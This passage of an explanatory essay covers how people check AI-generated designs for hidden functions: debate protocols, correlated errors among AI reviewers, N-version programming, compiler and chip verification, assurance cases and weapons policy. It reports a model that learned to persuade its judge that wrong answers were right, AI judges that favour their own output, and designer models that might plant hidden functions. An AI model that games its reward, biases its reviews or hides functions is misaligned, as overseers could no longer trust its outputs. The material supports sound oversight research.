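When an argument has three such levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions.

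Debate is less helpful for showing that a design does nothing beyond what was intended. The claim that none of its 99 parts is harmful is false if even one is, and a critic picking one part at random would have only a 1 in 99 chance of finding it. Debate saves work on such a claim if the critic can locate the harmful part, or if the designer model can supply overlapping evidence, such as several tests that each cover the same part.

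### Debate with real judges

These theorems assume that the judge gets the small questions right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who weren't experts in the subject. The study had 507 participants across all its conditions. In the main condition, each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

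The share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate seems to have helped, but guessing would score 50%, so 57.6% is a poor result for anyone who has to act on the answer. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

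The effect of debate on AI judges varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Anyone who wants to use an AI model as a debate judge should therefore test that model first.

Debate can also be part of training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on maths problems, with a weaker model judging its answers and those verdicts serving as the reward. The model soon learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the team added a critic that earned reward by convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, but it no longer fell as training continued. This is valuable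 in work without an answer key, where nobody could measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a complicated flaw.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and a user accepts an output only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of faults that both miss is then:

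0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured such correlations for AI models that had to pick the better of two answers. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and one with downloadable weights. The table applies these figures to the two reviewers and assumes, as in earlier examples, that 1% of outputs carry a hidden function.

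| Correlation between mistakes | Faults both reviewers miss | Acting pays if the loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 9,900 times the benefit |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | about 6,100 times the benefit |
| 0.42 | 4.8% | about 2,100 times the benefit |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 990 times the benefit |

Two leading models used together would therefore miss nearly five times as many faults as they would if their errors were independent. Replacing one with a less similar model may help, but such models were also less accurate in this test, so the replacement would probably miss more than 10% of faults on its own.

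The problem seems to grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Tan cites both results as reasons not to treat agreement among models as a guarantee that they are right.

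Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. They also cite earlier studies in which models favoured their own output. If a user asks the designer model to compare its mount with an engineer's, the model will probably favour its own.

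A majority vote among AI models can be wrong even when one of them has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to agree with one another and could outvote it. When safety matters more than speed, investigating any objection makes more sense than counting votes.

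Even very different reviewers need a specification to check the code against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without one, a reviewer from another company can compare the code only with itself, not with what the user intended. It cannot notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### Writing the same program twice

A second team can write its own program from the same specification and compare the results, instead of reviewing the first program. Engineers call this *N-version programming* when they run several versions together and take the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

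In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write, on their own, a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more. The programs were generally very reliable, but two or more failed on 1,255 of the million tests, far more than independent mistakes would produce.

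Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on the same test in 429 of the next million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the faults came from two similar requirements to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle containing them if the points lie almost in a straight line.

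Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. However, more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two good ones would outvote. The worst groups all failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their members had made the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed.

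These averages don't show how separate versions can protect against hidden functions. Suppose the owner of the electronic lock has two models write its software, and the bolt moves only when both programs send the signal to open. If one program secretly accepts a second code, that code won't open the door, even if nobody has found it. This protection fails if both programs accept the same extra code. Requiring both signals also makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, since a fault in either program can keep the door shut.

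### Checking the compiler and the chip

Both programs might also pass through the same compiler, the tool that turns readable source code into machine code. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that someone could alter a compiler to add a hidden function to other programs, and to new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in the source code.

David A. Wheeler worked out a check for this, *diverse double-compiling*, which he published in 2005 and developed further in a 2009 dissertation. It applies to a compiler that has supposedly produced its own machine code from its published source code:

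1. Compile the source code with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the original compiler, but its machine code will look different because another tool produced it.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new machine code with the original compiler's, bit by bit.

If the original has not been sabotaged, the two should match exactly, because two programs that behave identically have compiled the same source code. A mismatch needs explaining, though the cause may be harmless, such as a date stored in the file. The unrelated compiler can have bugs or even be untrustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain the same sabotage. An exact match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to check the source code for anything harmful.

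Chips need a similar comparison, because a factory could add something that isn't in the design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested such a comparison on four chips from different manufacturing generations. One group made 40 small changes to the design files, so that the files no longer matched the chips. Another group photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the altered files.

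The method detected 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the most modern chip, whose smallest features were about 28 nanometres across. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million basic circuit blocks, or roughly one in 3,000, few enough for people to examine one at a time. The method destroys the chip it examines, so a buyer can check only a sample and has to assume that the rest are the same. It also compares the chip with its design file, so a hidden function that an AI model had put into the file would count as a match.

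## Deciding whether to accept an output

After checking an output, a user may have a proof about its software, 3,000 passed tests, a reviewer's approval and one unresolved objection from an AI critic. She can't add these up, because they are different kinds of evidence about different things. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often make such decisions using an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

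### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

An assurance case for one property of the payload mount might look like this:

- *Claim:* the payload never gets hotter than 60°C in flight.
- *Argument:* by the heat calculation for the mount, the payload can't exceed 55°C while conditions stay within their expected ranges.
- *Evidence:* the calculation, resistance measurements on three finished mounts, and temperature records from earlier flights.
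- *Remaining doubt:* a rib might crack, or a nearby cable might add heat that the calculation leaves out.

The argument is easy to skip because a large set of test results looks convincing without one. In *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, Wasson and Holloway (2022) treat the argument as the core of the case and the rest as a package around it. They start with the conclusion that an aircraft system has intent, correctness and innocuity, break it into smaller claims and state what each one assumes. This gives the applicant and the official something specific to negotiate over, and an official who isn't convinced can point to the step she rejects.

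How doubts combine depends on the argument. If a claim needs five supporting claims to be true, and each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 2% = 10%, whether or not the errors are related. Several checks for the same fault reduce doubt, because the fault goes undetected only if all of them miss it. Another check on the mount's resistance can therefore reduce the doubt about that number, but not the doubt about the cable.

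People who want a design approved tend to collect evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent assurance case for its safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe and had missed the danger that led to the fire. This problem could become more common because a designer model can write a fluent case for its own design in minutes. Having someone else argue that the design is unacceptable would help.

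### The wing-spar study

Setting the standard of evidence before seeing any results also guards against this. Tan tried it on a tapered aluminium wing spar, 2.4 metres long, with holes to save weight and stiffeners to prevent buckling. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units of work and fixed an acceptance rule for each before the AI model generated anything.

| Acceptance rule | Units | Example |
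|---|---|---|
| AI-generated work must pass automatic checks | 1 | The program that produces the spar's geometry |
| A person accepts or rejects an AI draft | 4 | The stress and buckling criteria |
| A person decides, with AI advice | 6 | Whether the analysis is detailed enough |
| Established software does the work without AI | 6 | Calculating the stresses |

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the geometry program in a new session, without access to the checking software or to an existing program an engineer had approved. The checker ran Claude's program, reopened the resulting file in a separate process, and measured the surfaces, holes, stiffeners and overall size. Before the study, the checker had decided correctly in all 32 trial cases, which included deliberately altered versions of the approved program. If Claude had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program and put it through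 the same checks.

Claude's first program passed all 23 checks, and Tan used it unchanged. The reason to trust this program is the checker, not Claude's record. Tan notes that one success shows almost nothing about how often Claude would succeed. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a single pass is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

The stress results were harder to judge. Stress software divides a part into small elements, which together form a *mesh*, and its results should change less and less as the elements get smaller. Tan required each stress figure to stay below its limit and to change by no more than 5% between a medium mesh of 12,152 elements and a fine one of 47,046.

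On the fine mesh, the highest stress that counted in the flange, the spar's main load-bearing edge, was 246.5 megapascals, about 53% of the stress at which the metal would start to deform permanently. But the medium mesh had given 182.6, which is 25.9% lower, so the stress might have kept rising on a finer mesh. The stress in the stiffeners changed by 16.4% between the two meshes. The software therefore did not pass any of the four stress criteria, and Tan's rules left them to engineering judgement. Both buckling criteria passed because their results were well above the threshold and barely changed between meshes.

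Part of the problem was a gap in the rule. Tan expected a misleading peak where the spar is clamped and excluded that region, but another peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load enters. A later calculation for the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests the flange problem was confined to the ends. A similar calculation for the stiffeners still changed by about 13%. Tan reported these figures but didn't use them to change the verdicts. An engineer free to redraw the excluded region afterwards could easily have made the flange pass.

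Tan states several limits to the study. It covers one run on a simplified model of a spar, and Tan made all the human judgements without independent review. The checker has been tested and its code reviewed, but it hasn't been proved correct. Tan didn't show that the AI-written program was fully isolated from the rest of the computer. There was no comparison with people working alone, so the study can't show that the workflow saves time. Tan doesn't claim that the spar is safe or that the workflow as a whole is dependable. Twelve units passed, three needed further judgement, and the other two had no pass-or-fail result, but units that pass separately may still not fit together.

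For work that recurs, Tan derives a condition under which adding AI improves on the existing process. Let a be the share of AI outputs that the check accepts, and q the share of those same cases that people working alone would get wrong. Let e be the share of accepted outputs that break the written rule, and g the share that satisfy the rule but not the real requirement. If people handle the rejected cases as well as before, the share of good results rises by at least:

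a × (q − e − g)

For example, if the check accepts 80% of brackets and people would get 5% of those wrong, then with e at 1% and g at 2%, the improvement is at least 1.6 percentage points. If the accepted brackets are the easy ones and people would get only 2% of them wrong, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. A sound proof reduces e to zero but doesn't change g.

### Official rules for weapons

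Hardly any official rules on AI in weapons require this kind of evidence for an AI-generated design. Most concern what a weapon does in use, and a bomb with an ordinary fuse may contain no AI even if AI designed its casing.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but according to Breaking Defense, most of that review can be waived when the military need is urgent. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon wouldn't tell reporters which weapons had been through the review, so outsiders can't see how it works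 in practice.

This directive doesn't cover the bomb in the example. If AI designed a missile that selects its own targets, the directive would apply because of how the missile operates, regardless of who designed it. The bomb would still need ordinary approval, because the Department of Defense requires extensive testing and review of all weapon systems.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. One stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing and verification. The deadline passed in early September,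 but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December.

A newer Pentagon instruction covers AI outputs, but only software, so it would apply to AI-written code in a bomb's fuse but not to an AI-generated design for the casing. It took effect on 8 September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must review such code about as rigorously as handwritten code, or more so, and record which models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security.

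Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. This includes weapons designed by AI. Reviewers assess whether use would be lawful, for instance whether the weapon could be aimed at a military target, so they would look for a hidden function only if it affected that assessment. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, though it has its own policy of legal review. Britain and France joined on the understanding that the rules it introduced apply only to conventional weapons.

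New treaty rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two more years to work on proposals for regulating autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but others, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. These talks also concern how weapons operate.

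The most relevant proposal for nuclear weapons is the *fail-safe review*, a regular, independent and comprehensive assessment of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that all nuclear-armed countries need reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that people can test new technology adequately, but AI may undermine both assumptions.

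The proposal mainly discusses AI in intelligence, targeting and advice to decision-makers. But an AI-designed warhead component could also cause an accident, so it would fit the purpose of such a review if governments chose to include it. Reviewers could then ask for evidence that the component meets both halves of the always/never requirement.

In a 2020 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguished between the *predictability* of a military AI system, or how well people can anticipate what it will do, and its *understandability*, or how well they can explain why it does it. A system can perform consistently in tests and still be hard to predict in battle, because nobody can foresee every situation it will meet. The study is about AI systems in use, so it doesn't directly cover the bomb, but reviewers could assess an AI-generated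 design for both qualities. The Princeton radio chips, for example, may be fairly predictable although engineers can't readily explain their shapes.

### Rivalry and lower standards

States competing with each other may abandon even a good acceptance rule. If a rival is close to fielding a better weapon, a state that waits for more evidence risks a military disadvantage, which an ordinary workshop doesn't face.

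The earlier check misses 10% of hidden functions. If fear of a rival triples the benefit that a government sees in having the weapon now, the government would accept the same possible loss with a check that misses 30%. If the rival reasons in the same way, both governments lower their standards and neither gains an advantage.

Two countries could agree to keep their standards for checking designs high, but each would want proof that the other was complying. According to Help Net Security, inspectors once used neutron signatures to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, but an AI model gives off no comparable physical signal. How carefully a country checks a design is presumably at least as hard to observe from outside.

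American officials have openly argued for speed. Hegseth said in September 2026 that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quoted a task-force spokesperson who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A revised military targeting guide suggests that adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

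Checking also appears weak in some Pentagon AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey doesn't show that rivalry caused the gaps.

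All of this evidence concerns drones, targeting and other AI systems in use, so it is at best indirect evidence about how carefully weapons laboratories check AI-generated designs like Aires Tide.

Competition can also be a reason to check more, since a weapon that fails gives no advantage. The American navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads because of the expense. Many ran too deep or failed to explode, and the navy needed almost two years of war to fix them. The argument for haste also seems weaker for nuclear warheads than for drones, because a country with a working stockpile probably loses little by spending another year checking a new design.

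### Measures that don't depend on finding the fault

When some doubt remains, the user can change the design or restrict its use so that an undetected fault does less harm.

The user can ask for a simpler design, which has fewer places where something can go wrong. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, while a hundred can interact in 4,950. The user may lose some performance, as Krenn's team did with one of its detectors.

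She can also restrict the model to *parts she already understands*, such as standard bolts or a well-tested software library. Unlike new parts, these have a record of use that is evidence of how they behave, but only for the conditions in which they've been used. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software, which had flown successfully on the Ariane 4, couldn't handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed.

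An *independent physical interlock* prevents the worst outcome even if the main system is wrong. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Its makers had relied on software for protection that physical interlocks had provided in an earlier machine. The earlier machine had a similar software fault, but its interlocks had kept the fault from hurting anyone. To be independent, an interlock shouldn't share a power supply or sensor with the system it guards, or be designed by the same AI model.

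A *small first deployment* limits the possible loss. If a hidden function in a lock would cost $20,000 per door, installing 1,000 locks at once risks $20 million, while starting with ten risks $200,000. The trial also produces evidence, but a three-month trial would not reveal a fault that appears only on a date two years away.

The remaining option is *refusal*, which makes most sense when the possible loss is irreversible and the user can't get evidence about an essential property. In Tan's scheme, an output without enough evidence is never accepted by default. It goes to a fallback, to an authorised person, or back to the model. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, so referring the output to a person helps only if she has time to examine it and is free to reject it. Refusal also leaves the user with whatever she had before, which may be worse. An old lock that any burglar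 can pick may be worse than a new one she still has slight doubts about.

### An acceptance table for the lock

Suppose a model has written the software for the electronic lock, and the owner has arranged thorough checks. The evidence in this table is hypothetical.

| Property | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It opens on the correct code | It opened in all 300 trials | It might still fail up to about 1% of the time |
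| It opens on no other code | A machine-checked proof covers every code and every series of entries | The proof checker or the model of the processor might be wrong |
| The program does nothing else | A proof shows that it only reads the keypad and sends the opening signal | The surrounding software might do something extra |
| It keeps the code secret | A proof shows that the display doesn't depend on the code | Timing, sound or power use might give it away |
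| The bolt moves only on the signal | An engineer examined the circuit and cut the power 50 times without moving the bolt | Wear, heat or force might move it |
| The lock runs the program in the proof | A technician copied the program from the lock and found that it matched exactly | The copying tool might be faulty, or someone might change the program later |
| People can get out in a fire | An inside handle worked without electricity in an inspector's test | The handle might jam |
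| The specification is what the owner wants | Two people who didn't write it looked for omissions, and a different AI model suggested misuses | All of them might have missed the same thing |

The table has no total score, because a strong proof in one row can't make up for a missing fire exit in another. The owner has to decide whether she can accept the doubt in every row, given what is behind the door.

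She could reasonably accept the lock as it is for a bicycle shed, where the most likely loss is a few bicycles and a burglar would probably find it easier to break the door than to exploit an error in the proof checker. For a hospital's medicine store, she might first try the lock on one cupboard for three months, and keep a spare key in case it doesn't open.

An ammunition store needs more assurance that its electronic lock has no hidden function. The owner could add an ordinary mechanical lock from another maker, so that a hidden function in the software couldn't open the door alone. If the supplier refuses to release the electronic lock's program, nobody can prove that the lock opens only on the intended code, and random testing can't supply that proof. In that case, the owner should refuse the electronic lock if it would be the only thing keeping people out of the ammunition.

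Acceptance applies only to the version and the use that she checked. If the supplier updates the program, the proofs and the exact match don't count until someone repeats them. If she moves the lock from the bicycle shed to the ammunition store, the evidence stays the same, but she has to decide again.
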